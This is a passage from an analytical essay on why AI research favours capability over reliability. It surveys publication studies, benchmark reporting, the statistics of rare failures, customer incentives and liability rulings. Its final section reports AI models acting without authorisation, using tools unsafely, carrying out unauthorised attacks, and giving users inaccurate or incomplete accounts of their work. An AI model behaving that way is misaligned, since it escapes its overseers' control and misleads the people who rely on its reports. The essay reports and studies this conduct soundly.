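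*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how safety research treats racism, sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences into almost the same four classes. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, close to the other count's 6.1% for that year. The growth of safety research is therefore probably real, although both counts include the same three large conferences and used DeepSeek models.

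Silva kept reliability separate so that ordinary improvements wouldn't count as safety research. The border between reliability and safety is partly a matter of convention. For example, Silva counts resistance to deliberately misleading inputs as reliability in an image-recognition program, but as safety in a language model. In the first round of sorting, 88% of the papers fell under neither safety nor ethics, and Silva's main results don't split these into reliability and general research.

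### Papers that discuss what models get wrong

The best evidence that researchers are not neglecting errors comes from Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*. They searched almost 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025 for those that discuss the limitations of language models. By early 2025, these made up more than 30% of all papers on language models, and their number had grown faster than the total for language models.

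This result depends on which papers count as being about limitations. A language model rated each abstract from 0 (no mention of language models) to 5 (entirely about their limitations), and Kostikova and colleagues counted every paper rated 3 or more. A 3 means that the abstract discusses one or two limitations in some detail, but not as its main subject. The table shows how the result changes with the cut-off, as a share of all papers that mention language models over the whole period.

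| Ratings counted | Papers | Share of papers on language models |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | 14,648 | 28% |
| 4 and 5 | 7,317 | 14% |
| 5 only | 559 | 1% |

A stricter cut-off isn't necessarily more accurate. A paper that presents a fix for hallucinations but mentions the problem only briefly would get a 2, and the study leaves out all 24,721 papers with that rating. The ratings measure how much researchers write about limitations in their abstracts, which is only a rough guide to how much work goes into fixing them. The model's ratings agreed with human ratings almost as well as human ratings agreed with one another, though the model's tended to be too high.

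Many of these limitations also have little to do with reliability, so the 30% includes a good deal of research on capability. The most common topic was reasoning, and a model that can never solve a certain kind of puzzle lacks a capability. Other topics include social bias, resistance to attacks and the cost of running models. Hallucination does belong to reliability, and its share of preprints (papers that researchers post online before review) on language models more than tripled from 2022 to 2023.

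### Companies and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares what companies and universities publish on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). It covers 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, written at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, including Stanford and MIT.

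With the help of a language model, Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 of these papers, about 12%, as research on safety and reliability. Many papers have authors from several institutions, so they also divided the credit for each paper by author. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. Counted this way, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

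The companies therefore devoted a larger share of their published research to these subjects than the universities did. But the category also includes privacy, bias and research on making models follow their developers' intentions, so the share for reliability alone is probably well below these figures.

A separate search for terms such as "hallucinations", "coding errors" and "factual error" comes closer to measuring reliability research. After credit was divided, the search found 24 company papers and 28 university papers, or about 1.6% and 0.8% of their totals. These shares understate reliability research because the search didn't include words like "calibration" or "consistency". Only 55% of the papers it found had been classed as safety and reliability, so the 12% and 16% for that broader category also leave out a good deal of research on errors.

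Strauss and colleagues are most concerned about the lack of research on systems in everyday use. They searched for eight areas of risk, including medicine, finance, misinformation and the errors just described, and found them in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Companies published more papers on errors than on any of the other seven areas. The gap between universities and companies was widest in medicine (53 papers to 9) and misinformation (53 to 8), although universities published only 2.3 times as many papers overall.

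A keyword shows what a paper is about, but not where its evidence comes from. A laboratory test of a medical chatbot would count towards the 4% or 6%, while a study of how office workers use a writing assistant might not. Silva examined the papers' evidence and found that 0.8% of safety papers drew on systems already in use, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers. There is no comparable figure for reliability papers.

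Research on deployed systems matters for reliability because some failures appear only in ordinary use. No laboratory test revealed that a lawyer would ask a chatbot to confirm its own citations, or that a coding agent would find a powerful access token in an unrelated file. Companies have detailed records of what their systems do, but outside researchers mostly have to rely on press reports and small collections of conversations. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give approved researchers access to more of these records while protecting customers' privacy.

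Counting papers also doesn't measure their influence. Company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Among papers on errors, the 24 from companies had 971 citations and the 28 from universities had 282. A company can therefore publish little on a problem and still shape how others work on it. The study also ends in March 2025, before many of the agents that now act on live data came into use.

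### What developers choose to report

Developers usually publish some test results with a new model. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), compares which results they published for seven leading models. Developers reported 36 of 63 possible results on nine capability benchmarks, but only five of 63 on nine "responsible AI" benchmarks.

Most of this difference doesn't concern reliability. Of the nine responsible AI benchmarks, only SimpleQA tests whether a model gets facts right. The others cover matters such as bias, manipulation and resistance to misuse. But the capability list includes Humanity's Last Exam, which reports calibration as well as accuracy, and τ²-bench, a successor to the customer service benchmark that introduced pass^k. A developer can report a τ²-bench score without giving results for repeated tries, so a tick in the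 capability list doesn't show that the developer measured consistency.

Stanford HAI also warns that the empty spaces don't mean developers ignore these problems. Developers test their models internally but seldom publish results that customers can compare, so the figures cover much less than developers know.

Outside testers fill part of the gap, and Stanford HAI says that factual accuracy testing is maturing. In one ranking, the 15 best models add false information to 1.8% to 5.4% of their summaries of news articles. Another benchmark, KaBLE, tests whether models can tell knowledge from belief. GPT-4o correctly answered 98.2% of the questions about true beliefs, but only 64.4% of those in which the user claimed to believe something false.

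A count of the laboratories' own publications is less informative. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used a language model to classify each by title as safety, capabilities or other. The share on safety rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic.

These trends have several problems. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website that Finke didn't search. DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers its share. None of the three categories is reliability, so a post on reducing hallucinations might end up in any of them. Finke says the measurement is accurate but its connection to the real question is dubious.

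### Public programmes and company spending

Governments have paid for some research on dependable AI. The French programme Confiance.ai, which ran from 2021 to 2024 with a budget of about €45 million, brought together manufacturers such as Airbus, Renault and Thales to make AI trustworthy enough for products like cars and aircraft. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and the charity Open Philanthropy announced a $20 million programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, for research on preventing dangerous failures in systems that learn from data. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which began in 2024 and aims to prove mathematically that a system will stay within agreed limits.

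These budgets show that reliability has public support, but they can't be used to calculate its share of public spending on AI. The programmes cover different periods, and at least the British one is also meant to guard against unwanted aims in very advanced systems. Ordinary research grants can also pay for reliability work that budgets for reliable AI don't include. For example, a university group may spend half of a general machine learning grant on calibration.

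Less is known about companies, because the leading developers don't publish what they spend on making their models more reliable. The closest thing to a figure may be OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team called Superalignment. But the team's task was to control future systems much more intelligent than people, not to reduce ordinary mistakes, so the promise doesn't indicate what OpenAI spends on reliability. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

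In a survey of organisations that use AI, Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey found that 48% named tight budgets as an obstacle to responsible AI, and 59% named a lack of knowledge. Responsible AI includes privacy and fairness as well as reliability, and these figures do not show how much the organisations spend on it.

Comparing public programmes worth tens of millions with the far larger sums that companies invest in data centers is misleading, because data centers aren't used only to make models more capable. Companies use the same chips to train new models, answer customers' questions, test for errors and retrain models to make fewer of them. Much of the investment pays for serving more customers. The buildings and equipment also last for years, while research grants mostly pay salaries.

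A fairer comparison would measure how much of a single company's staff time and computing power goes to making a model succeed at new tasks, and how much goes to making it succeed every time at tasks it can already do. The split would be hard to work out even with full access to the company's accounts. Training a model to check its own code, for example, may help it solve harder problems and also make it more consistent on easy ones.

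### Work that never becomes a paper

The opposing view is that reliability research only looks small because most of it happens inside companies and is never published, so counts of conference papers miss it. When customers complain that a chatbot invents sources, its developer has good reason to fix the problem but little reason to tell competitors how. The fix may be better training examples, a new reward, or software that checks the answer before the customer sees it.

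Published test results show gains from such work. In one test, OpenAI removed the charts from questions about charts, so the right response was to point out that the image was missing. OpenAI reported that its o3 model still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, did so 9% of the time. Developers report other improvements of this kind in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model.

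The large fall from 86.7% to 9% is hard to explain as a side effect of greater knowledge, because a model can't know what was in a missing chart, however much it has learned. The model had to become more willing to say that it couldn't answer. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and the test covers only one kind of missing information. A model can do well on a familiar test and still fail on similar questions, as the car wash question showed. The result also doesn't show how much work the improvement took, which could have been a month for one researcher or a year for a large team.

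Other improvements came from people who weren't doing AI research. Replit's separate databases, Railway's delay on deletions and the price check in Claudius's shop all limit errors or the damage they do, but any survey would count them as ordinary engineering or business procedure. A count of papers will miss more of this work as companies use more agents.

Companies also keep their capability research secret, which weakens the argument from unpublished work. In a reply to Finke, one commenter writes that the leading laboratories rarely share research that makes their best models more capable, while many still publish commercially useful work on safety. If so, published papers could overstate the share of research that goes to safety. Outsiders can't tell whether the same is true of reliability, because they can't see which kind of work companies hide more. Secrecy is therefore a good reason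 to distrust the low percentages, but it isn't evidence that the true percentage is high.

Improvements in test results are stronger evidence, because customers benefit from them whether or not anyone publishes the method. In the Princeton study, newer agents broke far fewer rules, but their consistency from run to run improved much less. Companies are evidently making progress on some parts of reliability, and a single percentage for the whole subject would not show which parts lag behind.

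### When a small share is too small

Whether reliability's share is too low depends on how much good one more researcher would do, so even an exact figure for the share would not answer the question. Brakes account for a small part of the cost of a car, and nobody concludes from this that car makers neglect them.

Having 5% of researchers work on reliability can be too few or about right, depending on what adding one more would achieve. Suppose a company has 95 researchers working on capability and five on reliability, and its agents cause 50 costly failures a year. If moving one person to reliability would prevent ten of those failures and delay a new feature by a week, the company probably has too few people working on reliability. If the move would prevent only one failure because the first five have already made the easy repairs, the current split may be about right.

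Records of harm don't supply the missing information either. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, added 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. But these include frauds that used AI-generated videos of celebrities, which are misuse of AI rather than mistakes by it. As with the court filings, the total depends on how many people use AI.

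The best available figures come from researchers who count words in abstracts. Developers could provide much better evidence from their own records by publishing how many failures of each kind occur per million tasks, and how that rate changes after a known amount of work. Others could then judge whether more work on reliability would be worthwhile.

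## Why capability draws more research: the explanations tested

Few people who build AI want it to make mistakes, yet less research is published on reliability than on capability. Right-or-wrong scoring of tests and the belief that capable models will become reliable anyway partly explain this. Other explanations concern academic careers, the cost of measuring rare failures, what customers buy, who bears the consequences of errors, and what safety researchers leave to companies. These explanations don't apply equally to everyone. For example, a university researcher needs publications and has little money for tests, while a large company can afford the tests but needs something to sell.

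### What researchers get credit for

University researchers build their careers on papers at the main conferences, where reviewers look for new methods and better results. A method that solves 3% more tasks than the last one is easy to present as progress, but a study showing that a well-known method fails in one run out of 50 may take more work and still not look like a discovery.

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19 and noted the merits the writers claimed for their work. In an early version of the study, performance was the most common, appearing in 87% of the papers, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). That paper also describes a feedback loop in which an emphasis on performance leads later researchers to pursue it too.

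Novelty was another common merit. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), notes that the writers mostly stressed a new method or theoretical result, and that conferences partly select for novelty. It describes the research as rather detached from where people use machine learning. Documenting how an existing system fails in a hospital produces no new method or theoretical result.

Interviews give more direct evidence about careers. In *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan and colleagues at Google spoke to 53 people in India, Africa and the United States who were building AI for uses such as health care and farming. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data causes trouble much later, often after the system is in use. The interviewees said that collecting and checking data brought little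 recognition compared with building models.

Both studies predate ChatGPT, so they don't describe the field today. A newer project, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), built on Birhane's approach. Three of its researchers read 100 abstracts and identified ten common values, including performance, novelty, efficiency and simplicity. Reliability isn't one of the ten, though generalizability and usability overlap with it. A list drawn from 100 abstracts is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that reliability has become a standard selling point for a paper.

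The weakness of this explanation is that "performance" doesn't have to mean capability. A researcher who halves a model's hallucination rate also reports better performance, but on a different test. When chatbots made hallucination a popular subject in 2023, papers on it multiplied within a year, although the reviewers and the demand for novelty were the same. Academic rewards seem to favour work that is new and easy to score, including some reliability research. They discourage other reliability research, such as repeating an old test 1,000 times or following a system through a year of ordinary use.

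Comparing universities with companies only mildly supports the explanation based on academic careers. Strauss and colleagues found that companies devoted a somewhat larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did. If academic careers were the main obstacle, the gap would probably be wider, although company researchers also publish at these conferences and may want the same recognition.

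### What it costs to measure rare failures

One success is enough to show that a system can do something. For example, a single correct proof of an open conjecture shows that a model can prove it, however many other attempts failed. But a tester needs a long series of runs to show that a system almost never fails.

Suppose an agent has the same chance q of failing on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)^n. A tester can rule out a failure rate with 95% confidence if that rate would produce so many clean runs no more than 5% of the time. The borderline case is

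(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 clean runs. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, and the tester needs many more if one of the runs fails.

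| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Measuring an agent's accuracy takes far fewer trials than showing that it rarely fails. If an agent attempts each of 500 tasks once and solves 80% of them, its true average on tasks of that kind is probably within about 3.5 percentage points of 80% (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/500)). That is close enough for most rankings. But if the agent had solved all 500, the tester could claim only that it fails less than about 0.6% of the time. To claim a failure rate below one in 1,000, the tester would need six passes through the benchmark without a failure.

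A good agent can also easily fail such a test. One that fails once in 2,000 runs has half the failure rate the claim allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure (0.9995^3000). Its developer would probably have to pay for a longer test.

Even 3,000 runs without a failure support a claim only about the mix of tasks in the test. A company that wanted the same assurance for each of 100 tasks would need 300,000 runs. When the developer updates the model, the company would have to start the runs again, since results can change within weeks.

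Testing alone is impractical for measuring very rare failures. Confirming that an aircraft meets aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft. Aircraft engineers therefore calculate much of the risk from how often each part fails and how many parts would have to fail together. Nobody can yet do this for a language model, because it has no separate parts with known failure rates.

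The cost of testing explains why nobody can show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, but not why researchers neglect the failures that are common today. GPT-5.5 failed about a fifth of its runs on Princeton's airline tasks, and a tester can estimate a failure rate of 10% to within three percentage points with about 400 runs. When failures are this common, reliability costs little more to measure than accuracy.

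The explanation also fits universities better than large companies. A developer whose chatbot answers a million questions a day collects 3,000 answers in under five minutes, but it has no easy way to tell which of them are wrong. An expert can check only a few, and an automatic judge makes mistakes too. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of the good answers and only one answer in 1,000 is bad, it raises about ten false alarms for every real failure.

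### What customers pay for

A new ability is easy to sell because a salesperson can demonstrate it. A reduction in errors is harder to demonstrate because the old version could also succeed at the same task. Users who check the output also deal with most of the errors themselves. When code from a coding assistant fails a test, the programmer asks again, and the assistant's developer still receives the same subscription fee.

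Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and checking an agent's version takes ten minutes. If 4% of the agent's results are wrong and the person redoes those, each task takes 12.4 minutes on average (10 + 0.04 × 60). Halving the error rate to 2% saves another 1.2 minutes per task. If the agent instead learns a second task of this kind, also with a 4% error rate, the person saves almost 48 minutes each time that task is done.

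A customer in this position would sensibly pay more for the new ability. The big gain from reliability comes only when errors are so rare that the person can stop checking, which saves the whole ten minutes. Until then, a developer may work on reliability for years and earn little extra from it.

Errors can do more damage when agents work unattended. Nobody checked the commands from the agents at Replit and PocketOS before they took effect, so customers suffered the full damage instead of a few minutes' rework. As more companies buy agents to work unsupervised, reducing errors should bring developers more money.

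Some advertising already points that way. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, leads with near-perfect scores on hard benchmarks but also tells customers that they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence". The announcement of its successor, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, focuses on professional documents, computer use and lower cost, and its section on safety and alignment comes just before the one on prices. Producing documents that meet professional standards also depends partly on reliability, so the order of topics shows only what OpenAI thinks will attract buyers first.

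The best evidence against the idea that customers care mainly about new abilities comes from a developer's survey, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. During one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. It asked what they hoped AI would do for them and how it might develop in ways they would not want. Claude then sorted the answers into categories and could record several concerns for each person.

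Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). The category covered hallucinations, false citations and checking that takes so long that it defeats the purpose of using AI, which one American respondent described as a permanent "fact-check tax".

Anthropic also looked for benefits and harms that people mentioned anywhere in their interviews. 22% valued AI's help with decisions, while 37% complained that its unreliability got in the way of good ones. This was the only one of the study's five benefit-harm pairs in which the harm came up more often. About four in five of those who raised the harm had seen it themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had seen it, yet lawyers were also the most likely to report that AI had actually helped their decisions.

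The lawyers' answers show why complaints may not turn into commercial pressure, since people can dislike the errors, keep checking for them and still find the product worth paying for. Across the survey, 67% viewed AI positively overall, and concern about jobs predicted people's attitudes better than any other concern. Unreliability was often one worry among several rather than the main one. A company could conclude from these results that errors annoy its customers but don't drive them away.

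That conclusion would be hasty, because the survey reached only people who were still using Claude. It missed anyone who had given up on it because of invented facts, so the figures may understate how much business developers lose to errors. The order of the questions could also have affected the answers, since the interviewer asked about hopes first and then about concerns that ran against them. 11.7% complained of too many restrictions, so a developer can't assume that every customer would welcome a more cautious model.

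The survey can't measure how much people would pay for fewer errors. A better test would be to offer customers two versions of an assistant at the same price, one that can do more and one that is wrong less often, and see which they still use after three months.

### Who pays for a false answer

A company has less reason to prevent its AI system's false answers if the people who rely on them bear the losses. Courts can change this by making the company pay for those losses.

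The best-known case is Moffatt v. Air Canada, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after the trip, and the airline refused to pay.

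Air Canada argued that the correct rule was on another page of its website, which the chatbot had linked to. It also suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

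The conversation took place in the month ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. This doesn't affect the legal point, because the tribunal cared about whose website it was, not how the software worked.

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich went further. It ordered Google to stop falsely linking two Munich publishers to subscription scams in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) analyses the decision. German courts had long treated a search engine as an indirect participant, liable for a false page only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement, because it combines sources into a new text and can assert things that appear in none of them.

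The older rule protected search engines because nobody could use the internet without them. The court found that this reason doesn't apply to AI Overviews, since the links already let people navigate the internet. It also refused to limit its order to Germany.

Google had argued that users can check the answers. The court replied that a summary that reads as complete gives users no visible warning that it might be wrong, so being able to check it doesn't free Google from liability. After the ruling, Google repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, 2026). A duty to verify would have done little for the publishers anyway, because they are harmed when other people read a false statement and don't check it.

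Vetrugno sees the ruling as part of a pattern. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have also accepted that companies can be liable for what their AI systems write, on grounds ranging from competition law to personal rights. But the law isn't settled. Security Management reports that the Munich order is only an interim injunction and that Google has announced an appeal. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court, which may rule on the question first.

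These decisions give companies a reason to reduce errors, but the sums are small so far. If one in 100 misled customers went to a tribunal and won as much as Moffatt did, each false answer would cost the airline about eight Canadian dollars on average. Many false answers do too little harm for anyone to start a case, and some harm people who never find out.

A company can also respond without making its model more accurate. Since the Munich court pointed to the missing warning, a company might add a prominent one, or stop showing summaries for searches about named businesses. The company held responsible for an error also can't always fix the model. Moffatt's claim was against the airline, and the courts in the invented-citation cases fined lawyers, not the developers of their chatbots. Developers come under pressure in such cases only if customers such as airlines and law firms demand better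 products or ask them to cover part of the damages. In the Munich case, Google both built the system and published its output, so its incentive to fix errors is more direct.

Weak liability is a plausible explanation for companies' past focus on capability, because they had faced few liability rulings when they chose their research priorities. There is no evidence yet that new rulings have moved money or staff to reliability.

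### What safety researchers leave to companies

Some researchers who worry about the dangers of AI deliberately avoid working on ordinary errors. They argue that companies will pay to fix a chatbot that invents sources, because they lose customers when it does. Nobody earns money by studying whether a future system might conceal its aims, they say, so the few people willing to study this should focus on it.

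Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) quantify a related argument in *Safetywashing*. They argue that safety research should make models safer than ordinary development would. If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a company can present a larger model as a safety advance, which they call safetywashing.

To find out which scores behave like this, they first needed one number for each model's general capability. They took the models' scores on a dozen benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and used a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This number captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models.

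Ren and colleagues then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. They treated anything under 40% as low. For the last two tests in the table, the comparison is with accuracy on the same questions instead of general capability.

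| Test | What a better score means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Sycophancy test | The model repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −66.8% |
| Calibration error | Stated confidence is closer to the share of right answers | 20.1% |
| Brier score | The gap between confidence and outcome is smaller | 95.5% |

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Scores on it correlate highly with general capability, which supports the view that better models make fewer factual mistakes without special effort. Ren and colleagues mention the objection that truthfulness is another word for accuracy, which developers pursue anyway, and their figures support that objection for this benchmark.

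Calibration, by contrast, was only weakly related to accuracy, so models that know more won't necessarily be better calibrated. The chat models were also worse calibrated than the base models they were built from, with a calibration error 11.5% higher on average. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was worse in the more capable models. A developer that worked only on capability would not have addressed calibration and might have made sycophancy worse.

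The two measures of calibration disagree because the Brier score also depends on how often a model is right. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing methods on one model but call it highly misleading for comparing different models. The Princeton study of agents uses it to compare different models.

The models in *Safetywashing* are more than two years old, and they ranged from tiny ones to some of the largest open models of their time. Across a range that wide, almost any useful skill will rise with capability, but the correlation could be much weaker among the few best models. A skill can also correlate highly with capability and still need work. If errors fall steadily from 40% to 10% as models improve, the correlation is perfect, but the best model is still wrong 10% of the time.

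The argument for leaving errors to companies depends on a company losing something when its model is wrong. It loses little if the user never notices, as when a lawyer relies on a misread judgment and no judge catches the mistake. It may lose nothing if the harm falls on someone who isn't a customer, like the publishers in Munich. Sycophancy may even bring in money, because people can enjoy an assistant that agrees with them. In Anthropic's survey, 10.8% of users worried about sycophancy, less than half as many as worried about unreliability.

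A researcher who accepts both the argument and this reply would leave the visible errors to companies and study the ones that cost companies little money. These would include poor calibration, sycophancy, mistakes that only an expert can spot, and rare failures that cause great damage.

The priorities of safety researchers can't explain much of the overall balance, though. Safety papers made up only about 8% of those in the latest conference count. Even if everyone who wrote them had avoided studying ordinary errors on principle, that would not explain what researchers chose to study in the other 92%.

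### The release that OpenAI cancelled

If customers, courts and public pressure are making reliability more valuable, we should sometimes see companies give up a more capable product because it isn't dependable enough. OpenAI did this in September 2026 when, after internal tests, it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant to do harder work with less human help.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in the tests, the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI called some of this behaviour deceptive. Replit's agent had failed in similar ways.

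Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting on its work. Jain also described a trade-off, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The new model was less "lazy", meaning that it gave up less often when a task became difficult. An agent that keeps trying will solve more tasks, but it may also do things that nobody authorised. Here a gain in capability seems to have reduced reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that reliability simply follows from capability.

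The decision is good evidence that OpenAI now sees a downside to releasing such a model, because it had a release date, a strong competitor in Anthropic, and an annual developer conference a day away. But complaints from ordinary customers were probably not the main reason. Since July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face and caused other incidents, and researchers and officials were calling for stronger oversight, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. These events gave OpenAI reason to be careful about agents that exceed their instructions, even if it isn't any more worried about invented citations.

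The sacrifice was also limited, because GPT-6 Astra had just come out and OpenAI had added two smaller models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after cancelling its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI claimed the new model beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a benchmark of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

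It is doubtful that the delay produced a more reliable model. OpenAI's own safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults Jain had named in September. GPT-6.2 may still report more accurately than the cancelled model, since the comparison is with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. By publishing the finding, OpenAI gave customers a warning to check what the model tells them.

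Such progress is hard for outsiders to judge, as the figures for the other fault, going beyond what users authorised, show. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test with difficult or impossible tasks, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, zero cases in 100 runs, for example, would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Differences in test conditions can matter even more. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through other people's software, Mint reports.
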